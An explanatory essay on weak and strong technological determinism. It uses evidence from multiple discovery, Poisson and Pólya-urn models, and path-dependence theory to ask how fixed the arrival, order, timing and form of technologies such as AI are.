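# Weak and strong technological determinism, and what each implies for forecasting transformative technology

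## What weak and strong technological determinism claim

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and strongly shapes the society that uses it. The idea appears in popular histories that credit the printing press or the steam engine with starting a new age, and in news reports on how computers will change work. It also appears in current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), where some people treat very capable machines as inevitable and others treat them as something that companies and governments are choosing to build.

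Historians and sociologists have debated technological determinism for decades and mostly reject it, at least under that name. The dispute matters to forecasters because it affects what they have to predict. If the date and design of a future technology do not depend on anyone's decisions, a forecaster can extrapolate from technical trends alone. If they do, the forecaster also has to predict those decisions or state what the forecast assumes about them.

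### A claim about technology and a claim about society

Technological determinism combines two claims. The first is that inventions grow out of earlier inventions and scientific findings, and that politics and culture have little effect on the course they take. The second is that the technologies a society uses largely explain how its people work, fight, trade and govern themselves.

MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, which opens a collection on the social shaping of technology, judge the two claims separately. They find the claim about society partly right. Their test case is the historian Lynn White's account of feudalism. Before the stirrup, a rider who swung a sword too hard risked falling off. With stirrups, horse and rider could charge as one, but such cavalry needed armour, warhorses and long training, and White argued that Frankish society reorganised itself around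 an elite of landed warriors to support it. MacKenzie and Wajcman think this account works better as a parable than as history. The stirrup had no such effect in Anglo-Saxon England before the Norman Conquest, and among the Franks other conditions helped. Trade had declined, which left land as the only reliable wealth, and rulers could sometimes seize land to give to knights. On this reading, the stirrup contributed to feudalism, but only alongside other causes.

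They reject the claim about technology much more firmly. They point out that engineers do use science, but to solve problems and reach goals they already have, and that those goals explain the result at least as much as the available science does. They also think the mistake does harm, because people who believe that technology "just changes" ask how to adapt to it and stop asking how to shape it.

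So a person can accept much of the claim about society and deny the claim about technology. The opposite combination is also coherent. Someone could think that inventions arrive in a set sequence, whatever people want, and that each society then decides freely what to do with them. Even White, quoted in Chandler's (1995) *Technological or Media Determinism*, supports the second idea when he says that a new device opens a door but nobody has to walk through it.

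### History of the term

Histories of the idea usually begin with Karl Marx, who wrote in 1847 that a society with feudal lords comes with the hand-mill, and one with industrial capitalists comes with the steam-mill. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from this remark. The remark is a poor guide to Marx's views, though. MacKenzie, in *Marx and the Machine*, notes that it was an aside in a discussion of economic concepts and is historically inaccurate. Marx's long treatment of machinery in the first volume of *Capital* instead describes social relations in the factory shaping the machines.

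Chandler tentatively traces the phrase "technological determinism" to the American economist Thorstein Veblen (1857–1929). By the 1960s, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul was describing "technique", by which he meant every rational and efficient method in every field, as a power that had become autonomous and followed its own laws. The media theorist Marshall McLuhan attributed individualism, nationalism and mass production to print.

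Social constructivism arose in reaction to claims on that scale. It holds that social groups, through their choices and interpretations, shape what a technology becomes. Its adherents studied the development of individual inventions such as the bicycle in detail, including the rival designs, the dead ends, and the disputes that took place before anyone knew what the final form would be. The essay *Critical Constructivism* credits them with a lasting change in the field: scholars no longer accept arguments that deduce social consequences by assuming that technology follows a single scientific track.

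Allan Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, started his doctorate at Cornell wanting to explain long-run trends, in a department known for this kind of work. He recalled in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that he was told technological determinism was a straw man that nobody serious held. His later paper *On Technological Determinism* reviews how scholars use the phrase, based on 60 references, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for it in each of three leading journals of science and technology studies. He describes it as mostly a term critics use to dismiss certain kinds of claims. The sample comes from a field where constructivism is prominent, so it cannot represent scholars at large, and a critic's rejection of the phrase doesn't show which claim the critic had in mind. But Dafoe's description fits Chandler's remark that modern sociologists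 often use the word "determinism" as a term of abuse.

Some of the hostility to technological determinism is about language and responsibility. The historian Leo Marx, in a passage reprinted in The New Atlantis, objected to saying that a cotton-picking machine "transformed" the economy of the American South and set off the migration of Black farm workers to northern cities. He argued that such sentences draw attention away from the economic and political relations among people that produced the upheaval. Differences in method also contribute to the hostility. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that the closer researchers are to the people they study, the more choice they find, whereas researchers who look across centuries find regularities that no one seems to have chosen. He compared constructivists to students of waves who understand wind and thrown stones, but dismiss a colleague for noticing that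 the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The colleague is right about the pattern, though the others can fairly ask for a mechanism. Dafoe's proposed mechanism for technological trends is military and economic competition.

Scholars who kept using the term began to separate stronger and weaker versions of it. The 1994 volume, which Smith edited with Leo Marx, distinguishes hard determinism, in which technology itself brings about change and the results are inescapable, from soft determinism, in which technology is a strong cause that works alongside economic, political and cultural ones. The volume reprints Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay "Do Machines Make History?", which defended a determinist reading of technology under capitalism, and adds a new chapter in which he moves towards the soft view.

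In the same volume, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas that go by the name of technological determinism. The first is about norms, and holds that a society comes to prize efficiency so highly that it stops asking ethical or political questions about its machines. The second is about unintended consequences, the effects of inventions that nobody foresaw or can control. The third, which Bimber called "nomological" from the Greek word for law, is that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave only one path for technology to take, and society has to follow. Bimber argued that only the third should be called technological determinism, because the first makes people's values the cause and the second describes unpredictability, which is close to the opposite of determinism. By Bimber's standard, hardly any historians of technology are technological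 determinists.

### Five questions about what is fixed

The labels "hard" and "soft" mostly describe claims about technology's effects. Chandler defines hard determinism as the view that a technology is a sufficient condition for certain social changes, or at least a necessary one. He defines soft determinism as the view that a technology creates opportunities a society may or may not take. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, report much the same distinction in the media literature. This distinction is not enough for a forecaster, who first needs to know whether a technology will arrive at all, in what order relative to other technologies, when, and in what form.

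Strong determinism is the view that the order, rough date, form and main effects of technologies are fixed whatever people choose. Weak determinism is the view that feasible and very advantageous technologies tend to arrive eventually, but their date, form and use depend on people's choices.

| Question | Strong determinism | Weak determinism |
|---|---|---|
| Does it arrive? | Yes. With light engines available, someone was bound to build a car. | Very probably, because motor transport is so useful. |
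| In what order? | After the engine and ahead of its own accessories, as happened. | After the engine, but the order of much else was open. |
| When? | Within a few years of the actual date. | Sooner or later. Money, law and luck could move the date a long way. |
| In what form? | With a petrol engine, because that was the best design available. | With petrol, steam or electric power, depending partly on early investment. |
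| With what effects? | Commuting, suburbs and spread-out cities. | Different effects in different places, depending on planning and public transport. |

Weak and strong technological determinism nearly agree on whether a technology will arrive. People often cite long lists of useful inventions that did arrive, but these lists are therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two forms. Evidence about the order, dates, forms and effects of inventions is more useful.

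Few people hold the weak or the strong view on every question. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe takes the weak view of the order in which technologies appear. He suggests that someone could have invented the seat belt before the car, since people could already imagine fast vehicles and the value of restraining a passenger. He leans toward the strong view of the form technologies take. Electric cars existed early in the twentieth century, and some writers hold that more investment would have made them the standard. This is an argument from path dependence, the idea that outcomes depend on early events that later developments reinforce. Dafoe thinks many such arguments are probably overstated, because costs and benefits would have pushed development in much the same direction anyway. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, described an intermediate position, that foresight and costly early investment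 might have brought practical electric cars forward by five or ten years.

A technology's effects can also be open to choice at first and become fixed later. Dafoe observes that once Americans had built their cities around the car, dense, walkable centres became hard to bring back. Historians call this technological momentum. It fits weak determinism when the technology is being built, but fifty years later it looks much like strong determinism.

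Writers use "strong" and "weak" differently. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, defines the strong form as the view that technology follows an internal logic and dictates social change. Jedlička's weaker form allows for feedback from society but still gives technical momentum more weight. These definitions are close to the ones above, but have little to do with dates or designs. Jedlička also follows the tradition of using the label as a criticism, applying it to recent scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI systems and arguing that these scenarios leave out organised resistance.

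Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use "strong" and "weak" in a different sense. They divide commentators into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who do not. They then split each camp into strong and weak variants by tolerance for epistemic risk, which is roughly the willingness to make claims that go beyond the evidence. Strong transformationalists, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, call the transformation inevitable, while weak ones call it likely. This is a scale of confidence, and it is independent of how open the future is. Someone could be certain of weak determinism, or give strong determinism a 30% chance of being true.

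### A clear statement of each form

The plainest recent statement of the strong form is *The future of AI is already written*, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) published in October on the website of Mechanize, their company for automating work. They argue that, to a first approximation, physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation. In their view, humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and by much the same route, whatever it chooses now. They compare humanity to a stream that barriers may delay but that still reaches the valley floor. They support this thesis with cases of independent invention and failed bans. They conclude that AI that replaces human workers entirely is inevitable, because it will outcompete tools that only help people work.

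This is strong determinism, with little qualification, about whether technologies arrive, in what order and in what form. They extend it to effects as well, holding that certain social structures must emerge at given stages of development. They are less strict about dates, accepting that delay and regulation may be possible even where giving up a technology is not. They never specify how long a delay could be. The image of the stream is consistent with a delay of two years or of sixty, and the difference matters a great deal to anyone making plans. They also argue that full automation is desirable, which is a separate claim from its being inevitable, and they end by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have a commercial interest in readers accepting both claims.

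The neatest statement of the weak form is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture". In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if efforts at scientific and technological development "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. "Possible" here means consistent with physical laws and material constraints. Bostrom reasons that funding choices can speed up one capability and delay another, but that general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making the neglected one easier to develop. Eventually, he argues, even a tiny effort is enough, or someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route.

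The conjecture concerns capabilities, so the form of the technology can vary. An airship and an aeroplane would both provide flight. Under the conjecture, people eventually obtain each such capability, but there is no limit on how long that takes. Bostrom adds that what follows may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, on laws and culture, on individual choices and on chance, and that people may have a capability and never use it. In Bostrom's view, the conjecture is even compatible with a re-run of history in which the Industrial Revolution happened elsewhere, at another time, or not at all.

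Under the proviso, the conjecture predicts nothing if research and development stop across the board, for instance through human extinction. The proviso does not cover a ban on a single technology. If states banned one technology for ever while research continued in every other field, and no other route led to the same capability, the proviso would be met but the capability would never arrive, so the conjecture would be false. Bostrom allows for failures of this kind, and for cases where a capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try. He also says that one may find the underlying idea plausible without thinking it strictly true. Weak determinism is this looser position, that advantageous technologies *tend* to arrive, and an exception or two would not refute it.

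Bostrom illustrates this sort of knowledge with a traveller. We may not be able to say where she will be an hour into her journey, yet it may be quite predictable that she will have reached her destination after five hours. This is difficult to apply to AI because the conjecture predicts where technology will end up but not how long it will take to get there.

### Fatalism and free will

Strong determinism differs from fatalism, the belief that an outcome will come about no matter what anyone does. The two are easily confused, and Chandler finds the pessimistic versions of strong determinism little short of fatalism. A fatalist about AI would have to think that it would arrive even if every engineer stopped working on it. Barnett and colleagues need only believe that some engineers will continue because they have so much to gain, and that others will replace anyone who leaves. "Whatever people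 choose" then has to mean whatever people under those incentives are at all likely to choose. Read this way, strong determinism is a claim about incentives, and an opponent can attack it by showing that the incentives could change, or that enough people could hold back together.

Weak determinism is even further from fatalism, because a decision that brings a technology forward or delays it by twenty years, or determines which design people live with, can matter enormously even if the technology itself was inevitable.

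Both forms also differ from determinism in the debate about free will. That determinism is the thesis that earlier states of the world and the laws of nature together fix every event, including every human decision. It could be true even if technological determinism is false, because the history of technology might depend on small accidents, such as an inventor's illness or a lost letter, that have physical causes but no connection to a logic of technology. Technological determinism is also compatible with free will. Millions of people may freely choose to buy the same machine because they face the same prices and the same rivals.

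## Prerequisites and simultaneous invention

Nobody could build a telescope before people had learned to grind lenses, or light a street with electric lamps before they could generate current. Barnett and colleagues use examples like these to argue that technology forms a "tech tree" in which every invention builds on earlier ones. They hold that people discover this tree rather than design it. On this view, prerequisites limit the order in which inventions can appear. Once the prerequisites exist, many people can take the next step, so it hardly matters which of them does. The usual evidence for this is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention at about the same time. Sociologists call such a discovery a "multiple", and a discovery that only one person makes a "singleton".

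Prerequisites alone leave much of the order of inventions open. The telescope and the microscope both need lenses, but neither needs the other, so either could have come first. In *Technocalvinism*, the start-up founder Luke Drago objects to the tech tree on these grounds. He writes that nobody needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields, and that tools for defending computers can be built before tools for attacking them. Anyone defending a fixed order would have to show that only one next step was possible at each point.

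### Heilbroner's case for a fixed sequence

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) asked why Marx's steam-mill followed the hand-mill. He argued that the conquest of nature follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". A society cannot reach the hydroelectric plant before it has mastered the steam-mill, or nuclear power before it has lived through the age of electricity. He limited the claim to the technology of production, and to societies that want to develop it.

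He offered three pieces of evidence. First, he thought simultaneous invention suggested that inventors work along a well-defined frontier of knowledge. Second, he saw no great leaps in the historical record. Nobody in 1700, for example, was trying to extract power from the atom. Third, he thought technology was broadly predictable, and guessed that many scientists would be willing to describe its general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

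Heilbroner then argued that such a sequence should exist because technology depends on the stock of knowledge and on what he called material competence. Hero of Alexandria made a small steam-driven device in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large, reasonably accurate iron cylinders, and James Watt and Matthew Boulton had great trouble fitting a piston to one. Such competence depends on many industries at once, and therefore on specialised labour and accumulated capital, which both grow slowly.

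These constraints explain why an invention cannot come early, but not why it could not come late, or why two inventions that do not depend on each other came in the order they did. The absence of leaps doesn't explain these things either. Willingness to predict technology is different from success at it, and Heilbroner himself cited a catalogue of embarrassing forecasts. He also quoted the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who had counted 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. Heilbroner took such clusters as a sign of order, because inventions that do the same job tend to arrive in groups. But the 21 means of flying are also 21 forms that one capability could take, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that technology advances along a single avenue.

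He acknowledged that he knew of no empirical studies of the question, claimed only a prima facie case, and warned that it is easy to assume that whatever came next had to come next. Later researchers have been able to count only one of his three pieces of evidence, simultaneous invention.

### How common multiples are

"Are Inventions Inevitable?" (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries made independently by two or more people. They include calculus (Newton and Leibniz), oxygen (Scheele and Priestley), the prediction of Neptune (Adams and Le Verrier), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telescope, which has nine claimants.

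The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He added that this idea was itself a multiple discovery, since Macaulay, Comte and Engels had all put it forward. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, he called multiples "in principle the dominant pattern" and singletons the cases that need a special explanation. The historian John Hedley Brooke considers one of Merton's arguments for this among the more plausible. Scientists worry a great deal about priority, which suggests that they expect somebody else to make the same discovery soon. A singleton may then be a would-be multiple, where the other scientists stopped work when they heard that someone had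 got there first.

This may be true of many singletons, but it makes the claim hard to test, because a discovery with only one discoverer now also counts as evidence for it. A list of famous multiples also cannot show how common multiples are, which requires counting the repeats among all the discoveries in a field.

Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates of how often researchers independently do the same work. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished at the time, roughly 2.5% of projects end this way. Structural biology has better records, because researchers deposit almost every protein structure they work out in a shared database, usually before they publish. Between 1999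 and 2017, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. In evolutionary medicine, 197 of 3,488 new technical terms (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year, though some of those papers may have shared an author.

Another study searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of articles that later papers repeatedly cite side by side in one bracket, since such pairs probably report the same finding. It found 10,927. PubMed holds 29.3 million papers, but the method works only for papers with enough citations, so dividing the number of pairs by the number of papers would understate how often papers report the same finding.

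The rate is far lower for patents. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first, and the patent office held a special proceeding when two applicants claimed the same invention. It decided 1,329 of these disputes between 1998 and 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications, which gives a rate of about 0.02% even if every dispute involved a true simultaneous invention.

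So multiples are uncommon among ordinary papers and patents. Clancy also works out what such rates would mean for an idea that a researcher abandons. If each year there is a 2% to 3% chance that somebody else publishes it, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that all ideas are alike, and the second assumption is badly wrong.

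### The Poisson model

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested a simple model of multiples, which the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later tested. It starts from a stock of possible discoveries. Over some period, each of them has on average L independent discoverers. If chance alone decides who finds what, the number of discoverers follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare and independent events occur. The probability that a given discovery has exactly k discoverers is

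P(k) = e^(−L) × L^k / k!

Setting k to zero gives the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes, e^(−L). The share with exactly one discoverer is L × e^(−L), and the rest are multiples. Multiples therefore make up 1 − L/(e^L − 1) of the discoveries that people make.

| Average number of discoverers (L) | Nobody makes it | One discoverer | Two or more | Multiples as a share of discoveries made |
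|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 30% | 9% | 23% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 1.26 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

At L = 1, multiples make up 42% of the discoveries made, yet 37% of possible discoveries go unmade. Multiples become the majority only above L = 1.26, and at that value 28% of possible discoveries are still missed. Multiples can therefore be frequent even when a good deal of luck determines what a period discovers, though the next period may still make the discoveries it missed.

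L also depends on how many people are trying. Suppose ten teams work on a problem and each has an expected 0.2 successes in a decade, so that L = 2. The chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, compared with 18% for a single team. Merton pointed out that historians know who made a discovery but rarely know how many others tried and failed. He warned that a funder who gave only one grant per problem, to avoid "wasteful duplication", might make its solution far from inevitable.

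Simonton reports two tests in *Abstracts 1-199*, a catalogue of his own papers. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the numbers of discoverers on Merton's list and on that of Ogburn and Thomas. He inferred that many possible discoveries fail to occur, and that scientific and technical advance is "to a large measure indeterminate". In 1979 he used 579 multiple discoveries and 789 scientists and inventors to compare three explanations of such discoveries: the spirit of the age, individual genius and chance. Chance was the best explanation, followed by the spirit of the age.

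In a Poisson distribution, the number of discoveries with three discoverers divided by the number with two equals L/3, so L can be estimated from the 1922 list. Roughly 90 of its 148 entries name two people and about 35 name three, so L is about 1.2, which would mean that people missed about 30% of the possible discoveries. The true value of L may be lower, because Simonton thinks such lists leave out many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. Counts from whole fields give much smaller values of L, about 0.06 for proteins, 0.11 for the new terms in evolutionary medicine, and 0.0004 for patents.

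Part of this gap exists because the protein data cover only teams whose work overlapped before one of them published. The low figure therefore leaves out anyone who would have taken up the problem later if it had stayed open. The rest exists because Ogburn and Thomas collected famous cases from histories of science rather than from a random sample of laboratory work.

### Important discoveries have more discoverers

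A single value of L cannot describe both kinds of discovery, and newer data confirm that L varies. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) examined four collections of multiples: 264 from Merton, 1,434 from Simonton, 880 from the protein database and 624 of their own. They found their own cases by looking for papers that later researchers cite in place of the work those papers built on. When several papers displaced the same predecessor, they treated them as versions of one breakthrough. In all four collections, discoveries with many discoverers were far more common than a Poisson distribution allows. The same is true of Ogburn and Thomas's list, where more than 20 entries name four or more people, compared with about 14 expected if L is 1.2. Simonton could still get a good fit because most multiples involve only two or three people, and in that range a fixed L and a varying L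 produce similar curves.

The simplest explanation is that researchers crowd around problems they expect to matter. Clancy reports that the most popular group of related proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the others.

Frequent multiples therefore don't show that most possible discoveries will be made. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries, of which 100 are obviously important and have L = 3, while the other 900 have L = 0.05. People would make 95 of the important ones and about 44 of the rest. About 58% of the discoveries made would be multiples, as Merton's claim requires, but 86% of all the possible discoveries would remain unmade, and hardly anybody would have been looking for nearly all of those.

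Clancy reaches a similar view. If an important idea has a 10% chance of rediscovery each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years is 12%. He compares human knowledge to a tree whose trunk is robust while the positions of its branches and twigs are not. The fragile cases are ideas whose importance becomes clear only later. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in the 1860s to little notice, and three botanists rediscovered it in 1900. The timing suggests that someone was bound to rediscover it by then, though biology had gone without the idea for about 35 years.

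Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. Their data include only breakthroughs that happened, so the data cannot establish that conclusion. It is easier to accept their more modest claim that funding, infrastructure and collaboration shape how and when breakthroughs happen.

### When two discoveries count as the same

All these counts depend on how "the same" discovery is defined. Several people count as inventors of the "flying machine", which is on the 1922 list, but no two of them would count as inventing the same thing if the label specified the wings, the controls and the engine. Ogburn and Thomas knew of the problem. They admitted that Laplace's theory of how the solar system formed was more detailed than Kant's, and they left out the circulation of the blood because the two claimants had contributed such different things.

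Automatic methods have a similar difficulty. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) describes a way to find multiples from citation patterns. Of 80 papers that the researchers annotated, 64 belonged to a simultaneous discovery. But in 30 of those 64, the same authors had spread one finding over several publications, which left 34 that were independent.

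Multiples still occur under a stricter definition. *Re-inventing Willis*, a history of one family of mathematical models, counts a rediscovery only when someone reached the same result by the same route, and almost everything in that family still had at least two discoverers. Herbert Simon, for instance, published one of the models in 1955, and Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert arrived at it again in 1999. Such a rediscovery is good evidence that others can find a result, but the 44-year gap makes it poor evidence that the date of discovery was fixed.

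Critics also question whether the discoverers were independent. Most had read the same journals and heard about the same unsolved problems, and some had closer links. Li and colleagues treat Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA as independent of Franklin and Gosling's paper from the same year, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results before they finished their model.

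A determinist can answer that common knowledge is one of the prerequisites, so the theory predicts it. That is fair, but it means that multiples are evidence of where one connected community was heading, and a community with different journals and habits might have gone elsewhere. Clancy describes a partial test. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost touch with the other, and the share of their citations that went to enemy papers fell by 85%. The two groups' topics drifted apart year by year. The Cold War divided mathematics for much longer. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

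### Aluminium, jet engines, the telephone and GPT-4

Barnett and colleagues base their argument on a few well-chosen examples, the best of which is aluminium. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered that they could extract the metal by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Because both men found the same method in the same year, this is a rare simultaneous invention that supports strong determinism about the form a technology takes as well as its arrival.

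Hans von Ohain in Germany reportedly ran his first jet engine in March 1937, and Frank Whittle in Britain ran his in April. But Whittle had patented his idea in 1930 and spent years short of money, so more funding might have produced the engine sooner. The telephone is the most famous case but the least independent, because both inventors lived in the United States and had been trying to send several telegraph messages along one wire. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing an almost identical design.

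Barnett and colleagues use these cases to argue that technologies routinely emerge soon after they become possible. Simultaneous invention cannot show that, because two inventors may reach the same result at about the same time but long after the prerequisites were in place. Hall and Héroult both needed a large and cheap supply of current, and the dynamo that could provide it dates from 1866–67, nearly 20 years earlier, though it took time to become cheap. Gilfillan estimated in 1935 that an invention took on average about 50 years to get from the first serious work to important use.

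Their AI example does measure the right interval. They infer from the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that enough computing power to train a model at GPT-4's level became available only around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and that short delay is consistent with invention following quickly on its prerequisites.

It is a single case, though, and the starting date is less fixed than it looks. Nvidia's revenue depended on what customers chose to buy. Had they spent less on chips, the same computing power would have become available later, and a model trained two years after that would still fit the rule. Computing power was also only one prerequisite. Drago points out that Google chose to publish the transformer, the design GPT-4 is based on, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion dollars from donors who expected no return. He also lists the release of ChatGPT,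 but that came after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, so it can only have affected later models.

Drago concludes that such choices brought general intelligence decades closer. He doesn't estimate how long other people would have taken to do the same things, and the evidence on multiples suggests it might not have been long. Several firms had models comparable to GPT-4 within about a year of its release. They already knew it could be done, so they were not independent discoverers, but they had the staff, the chips and the motive. By the early 2020s many people expected large language models to matter, and L is high for ideas like that. The arrival of these models is therefore unlikely to have depended on one company. Their timing was less fixed, because the money for chips and researchers could have come earlier or later.

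Drago also calls the determinist position unfalsifiable, and he has a point about dates. When an invention arrives late, anyone can say that some prerequisite must have been missing. The claim becomes testable only if its defenders list the prerequisites in advance and state how long a delay would count against it.

### Order, date, form and use

Multiples are good evidence against the idea that invention is random or depends on a few irreplaceable people. Merton still thought genius was real. He described a genius as someone whose discoveries would otherwise have taken a considerable number of lesser scientists to make. Losing such a person delays several discoveries but probably prevents few of them.

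The evidence supports the view that the order of inventions is only partly fixed. Prerequisites must come first, and multiples (independent inventions of the same thing at about the same time) show that people often pursue the same next step, though partly because of what they have read and what somebody will pay for. Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, thinks that policy can probably have a large effect on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major ones tend to appear eventually. A multiple shows that losing one inventor would have caused little delay, but not what would have happened if the whole field had lost its funding or researchers had lost interest in the problem.

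The form that a discovery or invention takes is even less fixed. In 1936, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both showed that there are mathematical questions no mechanical procedure can settle, Church using a notation for functions and Turing an imaginary machine. Li and colleagues remark that science would have advanced just as well if Church's approach had become dominant. The essay *technological inevitability* (2008) reports a similar finding from Thomas Hughes's history of electric power, where the same basic discoveries could have led to several kinds of machine.

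An invention can go unused even when two countries develop it independently. Heilbroner gives the example of interchangeable parts, which manufacturers introduced in France and then independently in England. Neither government took much interest, there was no market incentive, and the system did not become established in either country. It succeeded in the United States, where labour was expensive, there was no guild tradition and the government paid for it.

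## How open the direction of technology is

Multiple discovery is evidence about where one connected community was heading, but not about whether people who started somewhere else would have ended up with the same technologies. In 1989 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and argued that a tiny change early on would have led to radically different creatures. Clancy similarly asks whether a second run of human history would again produce wheels, steam engines and computers.

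How open the direction of technology is depends on how loosely we describe an invention. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly notes that historians have listed 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Edison. Kelly thinks a claim of inevitability would require the same "abstracted" inventions to reappear in roughly the same order. A forecast of some kind of electric lamp is much more likely to be right than a forecast of a lamp with Edison's filament.

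### A vast space and a small useful part

Clancy argues that path dependence is strong but has limits. He starts from the idea that most inventions combine things that already exist. In *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, he calculates that 266 ideas allow about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Even pairs of ideas soon become too numerous to test. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1% of those work, people gain 49 new ideas, and the resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs. A few rounds later there are 153 million untried pairs. If each costs $1 million to test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests. From then on people leave most pairs untested, and what they find depends on where they look. Clancy considers the actual search haphazard and incomplete. Of the ideas that people do find, a few gain an early lead, often by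 accident, and then attract most of the later users and improvements.

A large number of possible combinations doesn't by itself show that the direction of technology is open, though, because the combinations may all be variants of the same technology. The economist Brian Arthur points out in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) that a typewriter with 40 keys has about 10⁴⁷ possible layouts, but a machine with any of these layouts is still a typewriter.

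This is close to the second half of Clancy's argument. The useful part of the space may be small, as it may be in biology, and people can probably discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. Unlike evolution, inventors can also look ahead. The mathematician Henri Poincaré reported that useless combinations of ideas hardly ever entered his mind, so he chose among promising ones.

A 2021 model by the economist Charles Jones shows how much this ability could matter. Jones supposes that the quality of combinations follows a bell curve. Once the best known technology is five standard deviations above average, people must consider more than three million combinations, on average, to find a better one. But the number of combinations also grows very fast, and if sorting through them takes no resources, the two effects cancel out and productivity grows at a steady rate. Growth in rich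 countries has been fairly steady for a century, which fits both this model and an older one by Martin Weitzman, in which people cannot search everything and growth depends on how much they spend on research. So we can't tell from the growth record how well inventors see ahead.

Clancy concludes that path dependence is "probably quite strong, but not without limits". He doubts that a second run of history would produce technology based on principles entirely foreign to ours, even if its timing, sequence and details differed. He bases this judgement on many literatures, and nobody has measured the strength of path dependence directly.

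### How early leads grow

The Pólya urn, which Mailler (2023) explains in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*, is a simple model of early leads. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, you draw a ball at random and put it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two reds and one blue, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

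Any particular sequence of n draws with r reds and b blues has the probability

r! × b! / (n + 1)!

and there are n! / (r! × b!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives 1/(n + 1), whatever r is. Every possible total is therefore equally likely. After 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and it is as likely to contain one red ball as 50 or 99.

The share of red still settles, because each draw changes it less as the balls accumulate. The first draw moves it from 50% to 67% or 33%, while the thousandth moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can predict the final share at the start, when every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, but someone who watches for long enough can tell where it will end up.

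The urn becomes more predictable if it starts with more balls. With 100 of each colour, the final share of red lies between about 43% and 57% in 95% of runs, because each draw changes the shares less. Changing the rule can have an even larger effect. Suppose a red draw adds two reds and one blue, while a blue draw adds three reds and two blues. The share of blue then always settles near 37%, even if the urn starts with a million balls of one colour and one of the other. Strong determinists in effect think that technology resembles this last urn, where the rule determines the outcome and the starting mix and early draws have no lasting effect.

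Arthur's model adds people who choose between two new technologies, A and B, that are competing to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time in random order, and half naturally prefer A while the other half prefer B. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates the model with numbers. Before anyone has adopted either technology, a person gets a payoff of 10 from the one they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten adoptions of a technology then add 1 to its payoff for everybody, because makers learn to improve it or users benefit from using the same technology.

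At first all the adopters follow their own taste, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one with equal probability. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, its lead is worth more than the two points of taste, so even people who would naturally prefer B choose A, and B never recovers. The same applies in reverse if B leads. Sooner or later one of them must get more than 20 ahead, which with these numbers takes about 440 adopters on average. If A gets ten ahead, it already has a 74% chance of winning.

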